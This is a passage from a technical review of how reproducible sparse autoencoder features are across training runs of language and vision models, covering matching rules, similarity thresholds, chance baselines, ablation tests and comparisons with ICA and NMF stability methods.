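Besides its decoder vector, each feature has an encoder vector, a row of W, which determines which activations make it fire. Paulo and Belrose pair the features of two runs one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A feature counts as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. If feature 12 in one run pairs with feature 845 in the other by decoder vector but with feature 3,001 by encoder vector, feature 12 does not count as shared.

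The rule is strict, but most pairs were clear cases. On Pythia, the pairs formed two groups by similarity, one of close counterparts and one of vectors with little in common. Where the encoder and decoder pairings disagreed, the similarity was usually low in both.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders, for a total of nine. The share of features with no counterpart in any other run fell from 58% with two runs to about 35% with nine. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each of the other eight runs, only about 1.3% (0.58⁸) would have remained unmatched. Some features must therefore be much more likely to recur than others.

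The share of unmatched features fell slowly as runs were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline much better than one that falls to zero. Some features may therefore never have a counterpart, although nine runs are few to extrapolate from. The features that fired least often tended to have no counterpart in any other run, while those that fired most often tended to have one in all eight. There were many exceptions, including unmatched features that fired more often than typical shared ones.

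Unmatched features can still be meaningful. To test this, Paulo and Belrose had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read passages that activated a feature and write a short explanation of what the passages had in common. The model then used the explanation to predict which of 200 passages would activate the feature. Half of the 200 passages did, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72.

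Features found in more runs had better scores on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. The feature it was paired with in the other run responded to characters embedded in longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a single run probably misses some interpretable features. They regard a dictionary as one useful way to divide up a network's activations, not as a complete list of the features the network uses.

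### Reappearance probability

Nine runs show that features differ in how often they recur, but they give only a rough estimate for any one feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each had 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time, and learned from 1 billion tokens of web text. They chose one run as the "anchor" and looked for each of its features in the other 95. The reappearance probability of feature i is

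p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs with a decoder vector whose cosine similarity to feature i is at least 0.7) / 95

A feature counts as stable if p̂ is at least 0.95, which means it has a match in at least 91 of the 95 runs. It counts as unstable if p̂ is at most 0.05, which means it has a match in no more than four.

Icasso's stability index, Iq, depends on how tight and well separated a whole cluster is, whereas p̂ scores one feature from one run and depends only on whether each match passes the threshold. A feature whose best match has a similarity of 0.72 in every run therefore gets a p̂ of 1, the same as a feature that every run reproduces exactly. Iq would generally be higher for the exact copies.

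Unlike Icasso's published formula, p̂ doesn't compare a feature with itself, so a feature found in only one run gets a p̂ of 0 instead of a misleadingly high score. In this respect p̂ is closer to the outlier filter in consensus NMF. p̂ also doesn't subtract a feature's similarity to other features, so having many similar features in the dictionary doesn't lower a feature's score.

### Many stable features and a smaller unstable group

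The reappearance probabilities had two peaks, a large one near 1 and a smaller one near 0. When Gerasimov and colleagues compared autoencoder types, they found that 52% of the features in this setting were stable and 10% were unstable. In another table, they report 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size but don't explain the difference, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Since 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable, the other 38% lie between the two peaks. The average p̂ was about 0.75, so these features must average roughly 0.6. Many of them would appear in most new runs but not all, so a classification based on one or two extra runs could easily be wrong.

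The average p̂ is also the share of the anchor's features that a typical second run would match, so it is the figure to compare with the 42% on Pythia. Part of the gap between 75% and 42% probably comes from the looser rule, which ignores the encoder vectors. The networks, the dictionary sizes and the part of the network studied also differed.

### What the unstable features do

Stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. To test how much each kind contributes, Gerasimov and colleagues set the codes of randomly chosen features to zero and measured how much explained variance the reconstruction lost. To allow for the difference in frequency, they removed four unstable features for every stable one. At the average rates, removing 100 stable features deletes 0.44 active features per token, while removing 400 unstable ones deletes 0.72.

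Explained variance still fell far more when they removed the stable features. They then replaced GPT-2's activations with the masked reconstructions and measured how well the model predicted the next token. Removing many unstable features made its predictions only slightly worse, while removing far fewer stable ones made them much worse.

Unstable features therefore matter little individually, but as a group they occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, so they aren't random noise.

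Gerasimov and colleagues also had another language model, Qwen3-32B, write and test explanations of the features, much as in Paulo and Belrose's study. The share of features with a perfect score was about 4.5 times higher among the stable ones. Each test used only 14 passages, so a perfect score is modest evidence that an explanation is accurate, but both groups were tested the same way.

Among features with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the explanations for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones. A typical unstable feature responded to words beginning with "Tor", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The difference was clear enough for GPT-5 to sort 88 of 100 explanations correctly after seeing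 another 100 with labels, without being told what the labels meant.

These averages are not enough to decide what to do with a particular feature. About 11% of the explanations for stable features mentioned substrings, and the Supreme Court example shows that a feature found in only one run can have a specific, testable meaning.

### Does more training solve the problem?

Longer training reduced the disagreement between runs but did not eliminate it, which suggests that stopping too early is not the only cause. Gerasimov and colleagues varied training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but increasingly slowly.

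Longer training therefore helps, but training on ten times as many tokens as in the main experiment removed only a small part of the instability. It is still unclear whether the runs reach equally good solutions or get stuck in poor local minima that they cannot escape with more data.

### A network that has learned nothing

Repeated runs might also agree because of the autoencoder's design or the text, even if the network had learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues checked this by repeating the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply and unstable features dominated, over a wide range of matching thresholds. The agreement between runs on the trained GPT-2 therefore depends on the network, not only on the autoencoder.

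The explanation scores did not reveal this problem, because autoencoders trained on the random network could still score highly. Heap and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that high average scores do not guarantee that an autoencoder has recovered features the network learned. A random network still responds differently to different words, so a feature's explanation may accurately describe the text without describing anything the network learned.

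This weakens one part of Paulo and Belrose's argument. A good explanation for an unmatched feature shows that the feature responds to a recognizable pattern, but not that the trained network uses that pattern or that the other run missed something important.

The control rules out only one source of false agreement. Runs on a trained network can still all learn the same mixture of features, which may happen when too few features are active at a time.

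### How much the figures depend on the set-up

The proportion of stable features depends heavily on the sparsity level and the activation function. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK autoencoders, raising the number of active features from 32 to 80 cut the proportion from 62% to 50%. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop from 64% with 64 active features to 3% with 256. On GPT-2, autoencoders that use the ReLU function and a penalty on large codes were much more stable, at 81%, but they explained less of the variance (83%, compared with 89% for TopK at similar sparsity). However, Brzozowski and Chung point out that another study found TopK to be more consistent.

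Dictionary size also affects how many features match between runs, though not always in the same direction. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that when an autoencoder with only 15 features was trained five times, 93% of the features matched between runs. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. But when Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 and rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

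Results can differ widely even on the same layer of the same network. Lim and colleagues' 64% came from layer 3 of Pythia-70M. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained ordinary TopK autoencoders on that layer, and fewer than 10% of their active features had a match above 0.7 when compared by decoder vector. Under Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule, the figure was below 2%. Adding a penalty on large weights raised it to about 35% but also eliminated most of the features. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit came from the smaller dictionary.

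The two studies used dictionaries of different sizes, and other training details probably also contributed to the difference in their results. A stability figure from one project is therefore a poor guide to the stability of another project's autoencoder.

### The same data in the same order

Paulo and Belrose gave every run the same data in the same order and varied only the starting weights, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. These experiments therefore test only algorithmic reliability. Even a reappearance probability of 1 doesn't show that a feature would reappear in a run trained on a new sample of text.

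This is an incomplete test even of the algorithm, because the order of the data also affects the result. Lim and colleagues also used the same data order in every run, and they think this probably made the features easier to match. None of the three studies that Brzozowski and Chung compare varied both the data order and the starting dictionary.

### Training on less data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, provide some evidence on what happens when the data change. They trained autoencoders on random samples of activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens, and compared each with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's rule to count shared features. BatchTopK, in the table below, is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch of inputs instead of for each input.

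| Network and autoencoder | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |

The shared portion rose with the amount of data in every case. Reconstruction quality changed much less, and even the smallest selections came close to the reference. One autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations almost as well as another while sharing few features with it, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the individual features would recur.

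Ghosh and colleagues also prove that runs on different amounts of data will eventually agree if the best solution is unique up to the order of the features and training gets close enough to it. The theorem doesn't show that real autoencoders meet either condition, and the levelling-off in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment suggests that at least one fails.

This test differs from bootstrapping because the amount of data varied, whereas bootstrapped data sets are all the same size. Ghosh and colleagues report that they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each selected activation only once. These statements seem to conflict, so some of the autoencoders given smaller data sets may have had less training.

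The runs may also have shared their starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues show three pairs of matched features as examples, and in two of them the feature has the same position in both dictionaries (number 2,782 in one pair and 1,507 in the other). Independent runs put their features in unrelated orders, so these matching positions would be very unlikely by chance. If the runs did share starting weights, independent runs would probably give lower percentages than those in the table.

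### Training on different text

A more drastic change is to train on another kind of text. The forum post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compared autoencoders with 12,288 features trained on GPT-2 small. About 55% of the features matched when only the random seed changed, but between 6% and 29% matched when the text changed. The 6% was between TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and RedPajama, a broad collection of mostly web text. The 29% was between RedPajama and the Pile, another broad collection.

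A feature that disappears in such a test may still be real. An autoencoder trained on children's stories is unlikely to learn a feature for court citations, just as ICA could not find a bacterial regulator whose activity never changed in the data. These results don't separate the effect of a new sample from the effect of new subject matter.

To separate the two, researchers would need to train on several equally large samples from the same source. The choice of sample might make little difference for common features. A feature that fires on 0.44% of tokens has about 4.4 million examples in a billion tokens, and another billion from the same source would contain a very similar set. A feature that fires once in ten million tokens has only about 100 examples, so its direction could depend much more on which documents the sample included.

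## When do features from two runs count as the same feature?

Every count of shared features depends on a similarity measure, a threshold and a rule for pairing features. Icasso involves similar choices, but the mathematics of ICA rules out many of the ambiguous cases that can arise with an overcomplete dictionary. In such a dictionary, two features can count as the same under one reasonable rule and as different under another.

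### Where a feature points and when it fires

Icasso compares components by their activity over the data. On data rescaled to have equal variance in every direction, this is the same as comparing the components' directions.

The two approaches can give different answers for a sparse autoencoder, because a decoder vector shows what a feature adds but not when it fires. Two features could have the same decoder vector, and so a cosine similarity of 1, but never fire together, as with codes of (2, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 1) on the same four inputs.

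Such extreme cases seem to be rare. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared features from two GPT-2 autoencoders, one with 768 features and the other with 1,536. Among pairs whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5, this measure closely tracked how similar the features' activity was (R² = 0.87). Comparing decoder vectors also takes much less compute, because it doesn't require running data through the autoencoders.

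Icasso's use of absolute values does not carry over to sparse autoencoders, because opposite decoder vectors usually represent different things. Jedryszek and Crook still used absolute cosine similarity, which can count a feature and its near opposite as a match. This could have raised the low matching rates they reported, but could not have lowered them.

### How far is 0.7 above chance?

Two random directions in a space of d dimensions have an average cosine similarity of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 768, that is about 0.036. But a feature compared with a whole dictionary has thousands of chances to find a good match. For n random vectors, a common approximation for the best match is

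√(2 ln n / d)

With n = 16,384 and d = 768, this gives 0.16; a more exact calculation gives about 0.14. Even the most similar of all 268 million pairs between two random dictionaries of this size would reach only about 0.2, so a similarity of 0.7 is far beyond chance if the directions are evenly spread.

The chance level is higher in spaces with fewer dimensions. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derived it using the same kind of reasoning, and the results were within 0.03% of the values measured on random dictionaries with 128 to 1,024 dimensions. In a small network with 128-dimensional activations, the average best match between two runs levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the chance level of about 0.30.

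Liu's comparison also shows why a low score should be compared with a baseline. In that network, reconstruction error levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, but agreement between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports cases in which reconstruction appeared to have converged while the decoder vectors agreed barely more than random vectors would.

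Real directions may not be evenly spread. Brzozowski and Chung found a shared offset in the cluster centres of activations from Pythia-160M, where the average cosine similarity was 0.36, and from DINOv2, an image model, where it was 0.30. If decoder vectors shared an offset as large as Pythia's and were otherwise random, the best chance match would be about 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.14 ≈ 0.45, which is much closer to 0.7 but still below it. Trained decoder vectors may share less of an offset than cluster centres do, so researchers should measure the offset in the decoder vectors themselves.

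The threshold of 0.7 also has an empirical basis. Leask and colleagues added features from the 1,536-feature autoencoder to the 768-feature one, one at a time. Features whose best match was below 0.7 tended to reduce the reconstruction error, while those above 0.7 tended to increase it because the combined dictionary represented the same information twice. This suggests that two features become redundant at roughly 0.7, which is a weaker standard than being the same feature.

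The threshold varies between experiments. Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for two autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B. Gerasimov and colleagues adopted 0.7 from Leask and colleagues' work and then varied it. A stricter threshold reduced the share of stable features for every type of autoencoder but did not change which types were more stable. Comparisons between types at the same threshold are therefore more reliable than the percentages of stable features.

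### Two matches of one feature can be unrelated

The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (0.71, 0.71). All three could belong to one chain of matches, although the two ends have nothing in common. In general, if two features each have a cosine similarity of at least t with a third, their similarity to each other can be as low as 2t² − 1:

| Similarity of each feature to the third | Lowest possible similarity to each other |
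|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 0.995 | 0.98 |

The last row corresponds to the filter that Kotliar and colleagues used for brain organoids, where near neighbours of the same program must also be near each other. A threshold of 0.7 doesn't guarantee this. For example, a chain of four matches, each turning by 45 degrees, can end in the direction opposite to the one it started from.

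ICA limits this problem because the components of one run are uncorrelated. The squared correlations between an estimate and all the components of another run therefore add up to at most 1, so the estimate can have a correlation above 0.71 with at most one of them.

An overcomplete dictionary can contain several strong matches for the same feature. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained autoencoders on DINOv2 and on SigLIP, a model that relates images to text. The two closest decoder vectors within a single SigLIP dictionary had a cosine similarity of about 0.975. In the three DINOv2 configurations, the closest pairs had similarities from 0.88 to 0.96.

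The number of near-copies depends on the type of autoencoder. In one comparison on DINOv2, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports an average of three duplicated vectors per dictionary for TopK, 26 for ReLU and 352 for MP-SAE, a design that selects its active features one after another.

If we link every pair of features with similarity above 0.7 and treat each connected group as a cluster, a chain of similar pairs can join many unrelated features. Icasso's average linkage is less vulnerable to this because it uses the average similarity between all the members of two clusters. It still has to cut the chain somewhere, and a small change in the features could move the cut.

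### Iq overlooks close neighbours

Iq measures a cluster's separation by its average similarity to everything outside it. With thousands of features, the nearest ones outside the cluster have almost no effect on that average.

Suppose we pool 163,840 features from ten runs of 16,384 each, and one cluster contains ten copies of a feature with an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.95. Including each copy's similarity to itself raises the average within the cluster to 0.955. If the features outside the cluster are random, their average absolute similarity to the ten copies is about 0.029. Subtracting this from 0.955 gives an Iq of 0.926.

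If ten of the outside features formed a second cluster, with a similarity of 0.9 to every member of the first, the two clusters would be barely distinct, but Iq would remain 0.926. Those ten are among 163,830 outside features, so they would raise the average outside similarity by only about 0.00005. In Himberg and Hyvärinen's brain recording, which had 300 estimates in clusters of about 15, an equally similar neighbouring cluster would have lowered Iq by about 0.05.

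The silhouette score from consensus NMF is better suited to this case because it compares a cluster only with its nearest neighbour. If distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, the average distance is 0.05 inside the cluster and 0.10 to the neighbour, so the score is (0.10 − 0.05)/0.10 = 0.5. If the nearest other cluster had a similarity of only 0.14, the score would be 0.94.

### When two runs divide the same concepts differently

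Consensus NMF groups its programs into K clusters, where K is the number of components in each run, and Icasso usually defaults to K clusters too. This works only if most runs find the same K components rather than dividing the data in different ways.

Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with coloured shapes. One dictionary might have six features, for red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The larger dictionary represents each coloured shape with one active feature instead of two, so training that rewards sparsity can favour it even though colour and shape are independent.

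If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and equally strong, "blue square" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so it matches both at a threshold of 0.7. "Square" also matches "red square", which matches "red", and so on until all 15 features are in one connected group. One-to-one pairs therefore can't describe how the two dictionaries are related.

Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They compared each autoencoder with the next larger one to see which of the larger one's features had a match in the smaller. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them responded to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller autoencoder reconstructed activations noticeably worse on inputs where such features fired.

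Other features in the larger dictionaries did have matches, sometimes several. Leask and colleagues linked all the pairs above the threshold, then swapped whole connected groups from one dictionary to the other. These swaps improved reconstruction on average, so the groups had corresponding functions even when individual features did not.

They also tested whether the features of a large dictionary are combinations of simpler ones. They trained a second autoencoder, with only 2,304 features, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of the first. It decomposed a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany, words that begin with a capital E, and other elements. Given only the descriptions of a feature's elements, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the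 decoder vectors.

Peng and colleagues found more continuity between dictionary sizes. In their embedding models, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger dictionary they tested, up to 131,072 features. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew, then returned at larger sizes alongside their narrower versions. Their theory predicts this for suitable numbers of active features, because a dictionary with "blue square" but without "blue" and "square" describes other blue things and squares poorly.

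These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a feature can match above 0.7 even if it has changed. In the coloured-shapes example, "blue" would appear to persist in a larger dictionary that contained only "blue square". A stricter threshold would help distinguish features that persist from those that have become part of a combination.

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes, but runs of equal size also fail to produce K shared components. In Paulo and Belrose's nine runs, 35% of features had no counterpart in any other run, which is about 11,500 features per run and 103,000 in total. Grouping the pooled features into 32,768 clusters would force most of these unmatched features to share a cluster with a feature they do not match.

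The outlier filter in consensus NMF would remove them first. The remaining features would still not form exactly K groups, because many appear in some runs and not in others, so k-means would have to merge or split groups to reach K. DBSCAN, which McConn and colleagues used for bacterial data, avoids this because it doesn't need a fixed number of clusters, but it can still join chains of close neighbours into one cluster.

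### One partner each, or the nearest neighbour?

Researchers can match two dictionaries without clustering their features. Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Gerasimov and colleagues match each feature to its nearest neighbour, so several features can have the same partner.

The two rules treat near-copies differently. Suppose one run contains two versions of a feature, a₁ and a₂, and another contains one version, b₁, and an unrelated feature, b₂:

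| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| a₂ | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Under the nearest-neighbour rule, a₁ and a₂ both match b₁, so all of the first run's features count as reappearing. The Hungarian algorithm pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, but a₂ and b₂ don't match, so only half of the features count. The nearest-neighbour result also depends on the direction of the comparison, because only b₁ has a match when we start from the second run.

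A nearest-neighbour search can show whether another run represents a given direction at all. One-to-one matching is better for checking whether two dictionaries contain the same set of features, because it exposes duplicates and splits. However, when there are two near-copies of a feature, a tiny difference in similarity can determine which one is left without a good partner.

The choice between Hungarian and nearest-neighbour matching has made little difference in published comparisons. Paulo and Belrose found that switching to nearest neighbours left the share of matched features essentially unchanged, because the Hungarian algorithm had already paired most features with their nearest neighbours. Gerasimov and colleagues ran the opposite check and found that the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%. The two methods could disagree more on dictionaries with hundreds of near-copies,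 such as those from MP-SAE.

### Do matched features have the same effect?

Similar vectors matter mainly because researchers expect similar features to play the same role in the network. Li tested this by removing a feature's contribution from one layer, letting the rest of the network run, and recording how its final output changed. Li then did the same with the feature's match from another run and compared the two changes:

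output error = Σ‖second change − first change‖² / Σ‖first change‖²

The sums cover all the test images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. For example, a match that changes the output in the same direction but half as strongly barely passes.

Li trained five autoencoders from different random seeds for each of three combinations of network, layer and dictionary size. Li then sampled 128 features from each autoencoder and paired each feature with its Hungarian match in each of the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per combination. A "close match" in the table below has a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the decoder and the encoder vectors.

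| Network and layer | Features | Pairs that pass | Close matches | Close matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 20% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 52% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 79% | 89% |

Every pair that passed was a close match, so the usual threshold is useful for ruling pairs out. It is much less useful for confirming them, since 208 of the 512 close matches at layer 6 of DINOv2 failed.

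Li's controls rule out a lenient test as the explanation for the passes. Li matched features into autoencoders whose decoder vectors stayed random throughout training, and none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any of the three combinations. When Li swapped matches among trained features, none of the 4,608 pairs passed. Li also kept every decoder vector in place but shuffled the encoder vectors among the features. None of the resulting pairs passed, even though all had a decoder similarity of exactly 1.

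A simple formula explains why a decoder similarity of 0.7 is not enough. At the layer where the removal takes place, before the later layers have any effect, the error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors, ρ is the cosine similarity of the two features' codes over the data, and r is the overall size of the second feature's codes relative to the first's. If the codes are identical, r and ρ are both 1, and a decoder similarity of 0.7 gives an error of 0.6. Adjusting the strength of the second feature could reduce this only to 0.51. To bring the error down to 0.25, the product cρ must be at least 0.87, so the decoder vectors and the codes must both agree closely.

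Li's fitted thresholds are consistent with this calculation. The best rule based on vectors alone required a similarity of at least 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder, and it mispredicted 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs. A rule based on the formula above, which takes the codes into account, mispredicted only 23 to 34. Li devised this second rule after seeing the main results, but it also made fewer errors than the first on a new sample of features.

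The formula is also much faster, taking about 0.01 seconds per pair at layer 6 of DINOv2, compared with 1.08 seconds for running the later layers. But it can occasionally miss a real difference. One pair had an error of only 0.18 at the layer but 0.45 at the output, and the discrepancy persisted on images Li had not used before.

Splitting explains few of the failures. If a feature is split into several in another run, removing all of them together should reproduce its effect. Li therefore fitted a weighted combination of all the second autoencoder's features to each original feature. This raised the number of passes in the last row of the table only from 1,790 to 1,852, and almost none of the additional passes came from features without a close match.

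The percentages may not apply to language models. Li's autoencoders were trained on only 4,000 images, or about a million activations, repeated roughly 80 to 100 times. They also had many active features, averaging 552 at layer 6 of DINOv2. More varied data or greater sparsity might improve the matches. The *Null-Calibrated Evaluation* study suggests that the gap between similar vectors and similar effects is more general. Its abstract reports that longer training improved agreement between decoder vectors sooner than agreement in activity and function.

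### Can the effect be stable when the features are not?

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, studied physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve equations such as the heat equation. For each of 18 networks, they trained three autoencoders with 512 features on 128-dimensional activations. After one-to-one matching, the average similarity between decoder vectors was only 0.35, and between 1% and 2% of the features had a similarity above 0.7. The best match expected by chance in a dictionary of this size is about 0.27, so the runs agreed little better than random ones would.

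Patil and colleagues then removed individual features and measured what fraction of the space-time grid contained 80% of the resulting change in the network's output. The average was 32% for features that tracked a physical quantity, compared with 59% for components from PCA or ICA. They report that this figure varied little between networks trained from different seeds, and conclude that the localized effect is a property of the network rather than of a particular dictionary.

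The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The comparison varied the seed of the physics network, and the published procedure measures the effects with only one of the three autoencoders for each network, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when several autoencoders describe the same network. The measure also records how concentrated an effect is, not where it occurs, so two features that affect opposite corners of the grid can receive the same score.

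The scores may be similar simply because the same sparsity penalty concentrates feature activity to a similar degree in every run. Patil and colleagues removed features from the last layer before the output, where the effect at each point is the feature's activity multiplied by a constant, so the effect is exactly as concentrated as the activity. A direct test would train several autoencoders on one network and check whether features that track the same physical quantity change its output in the same places.

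## What if components recur only as a group?

Two runs can cover the same part of activation space without sharing individual features. Suppose that three patterns lie in a three-dimensional part of a 768-dimensional activation space. Run A finds the axes of this part: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Run B finds

b₁ = (1, 1, 1)/√3, b₂ = (1, −1, 0)/√2, b₃ = (1, 1, −2)/√6

Their highest cosine similarities with any axis are 0.58, 0.71 and 0.41, so only b₂ has a match at a threshold of 0.7.

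Yet the two runs span the same space. A set of perpendicular directions captures a share of a vector's squared length equal to the sum of the vector's squared cosines with those directions. For the axis (1, 0, 0), run B's share is 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/6 = 1, and it is also 1 for the other two axes. Any weighted sum of A's components is therefore also a weighted sum of B's.

The captured share of a vector's squared length should be compared with what a random subspace would capture, which is r/d on average for r of the d dimensions. For three dimensions out of 768, that is 0.4%, so capturing 100% would be strong evidence that the runs had found the same structure. If the whole activation space had only three dimensions, any three independent directions would capture 100%, so the agreement would not be evidence of shared structure.

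### Blocks of components in ICA

ICA can separate a pair of Gaussian sources from other sources, but it cannot determine the two directions within the pair because the two sources form a round cloud. *A resampling approach to estimate the stability* (Meinecke, Ziehe and colleagues, 2002) uses resampling to find such multidimensional components, which are stable only as a group.

Their earlier conference paper, *Estimating the Reliability of ICA Projections*, describes the procedure. They run ICA once, bootstrap the separated signals and run ICA again on each resample. If the first separation was reliable, the later runs should barely rotate the signals. They break each rotation into one angle per pair of components, αᵢⱼ, and calculate how much that angle varies between resamples. The uncertainty of component i is its largest variance with any other component:

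Uᵢ = maxⱼ Var(αᵢⱼ)

This score alone would mark both Gaussian components as unreliable, but the individual angles are more informative. If αᵢⱼ varies widely but neither component rotates much towards any other component, the plane containing the two is stable.

Harmeling, Meinecke and Müller (2003), in *Analysing ICA Components by Injecting Noise*, added noise to the separated signals instead of resampling them. They mixed seven signals: speech, music, a sine wave, a cosine wave, uniform noise and two Gaussian noises. An ICA algorithm based on non-Gaussianity found five blocks. Speech, music and uniform noise each had their own block, the two Gaussian noises shared one, and the sine and cosine shared another. A sine and a cosine plotted against each other trace a circle, which looks the same after any rotation even though neither wave is Gaussian.

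The blocks also depend on the algorithm. An algorithm that used only how signals correlate over time put the uniform noise in the same block as the two Gaussian noises. A block therefore contains components that one method cannot separate, but another method may be able to divide it.

The outlier filter in consensus NMF would discard the members of such a block, because they point in different directions in each run and have few close neighbours. Icasso would keep them but give them low scores. Two random directions in a plane have an average absolute cosine of 0.64, so a two-dimensional block might appear as one loose cluster. In ten dimensions the average is about 0.26, so a ten-dimensional block would be hard to tell from noise without measuring the space its members span.

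### How sparse codes can leave a choice

Two sparse autoencoders can span the same space without being equally good. Representing (0, 1, 0) in run B requires a code of −0.71 for b₂, but codes usually cannot be negative. It also requires three active features, compared with one in run A. Sparsity therefore rules out many rotations that would otherwise work.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes the same distinction. Without a sparsity rule, an autoencoder's best solutions all share one subspace but can use different directions within it. In a sparse autoencoder, these choices of direction are no longer exactly equivalent, but for groups of features that fire together, several sets of directions may still work almost equally well.

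In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that this freedom is natural when a concept varies along a curve or surface, which they call a manifold. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, and those for years on a helix.

Two runs can learn different features from the same data even when codes are non-negative. Suppose the data are spread evenly around a circle and one run learns features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Every point lies on or between two of these features, so the run can reconstruct it perfectly with at most two active features. A second run could do equally well with features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. No features would match across the two runs, because each is 60 degrees from the nearest features in the other run, a cosine similarity of only 0.5.

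A dictionary can also cover a curve with many narrow features, each responding to a small stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on Llama and found something between these two arrangements, with many overlapping features representing each curve. Reconstruction kept improving until there were well more features than the curve had dimensions. On the curve for years, some features responded to the last digit, and so fired every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

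They then compared the autoencoders with one another. The decoder vectors aligned only weakly, but the codes for points on a given curve aligned strongly. This supports the idea that the group is more reproducible than its members. But the autoencoders differed in type, settings and random seed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. Also, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, any autoencoder that reconstructs a curve well must preserve its geometry, so some of the agreement follows from good reconstruction alone.

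### Do unstable features occupy the same subspace?

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on their 96 GPT-2 autoencoders. They first measured how widely the decoder vectors of unstable features spread. The singular values σₖ of a table of vectors give the amount of spread along successive perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their total gives shares pₖ, and the effective rank is

ER = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

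Ten equal singular values give an effective rank of 10. Two values of 3 and 1 give shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and an effective rank of 1.75, because the vectors lie mostly along one direction. More vectors can fill more dimensions, so Gerasimov and colleagues compared sets of equal size:

| Reappearance probability | Effective rank as a share of 768 dimensions | Approximate number of dimensions |
|---|---|---|
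| At most 0.01 | 0.59 | 451 |
| At most 0.05 | 0.65 | 498 |
| At least 0.95 | 0.81 | 620 |
| At least 0.99 | 0.80 | 617 |

Unstable features are therefore more concentrated than stable ones, but they still spread over more than half of the space, which restricts them much less than a plane or a circle would.

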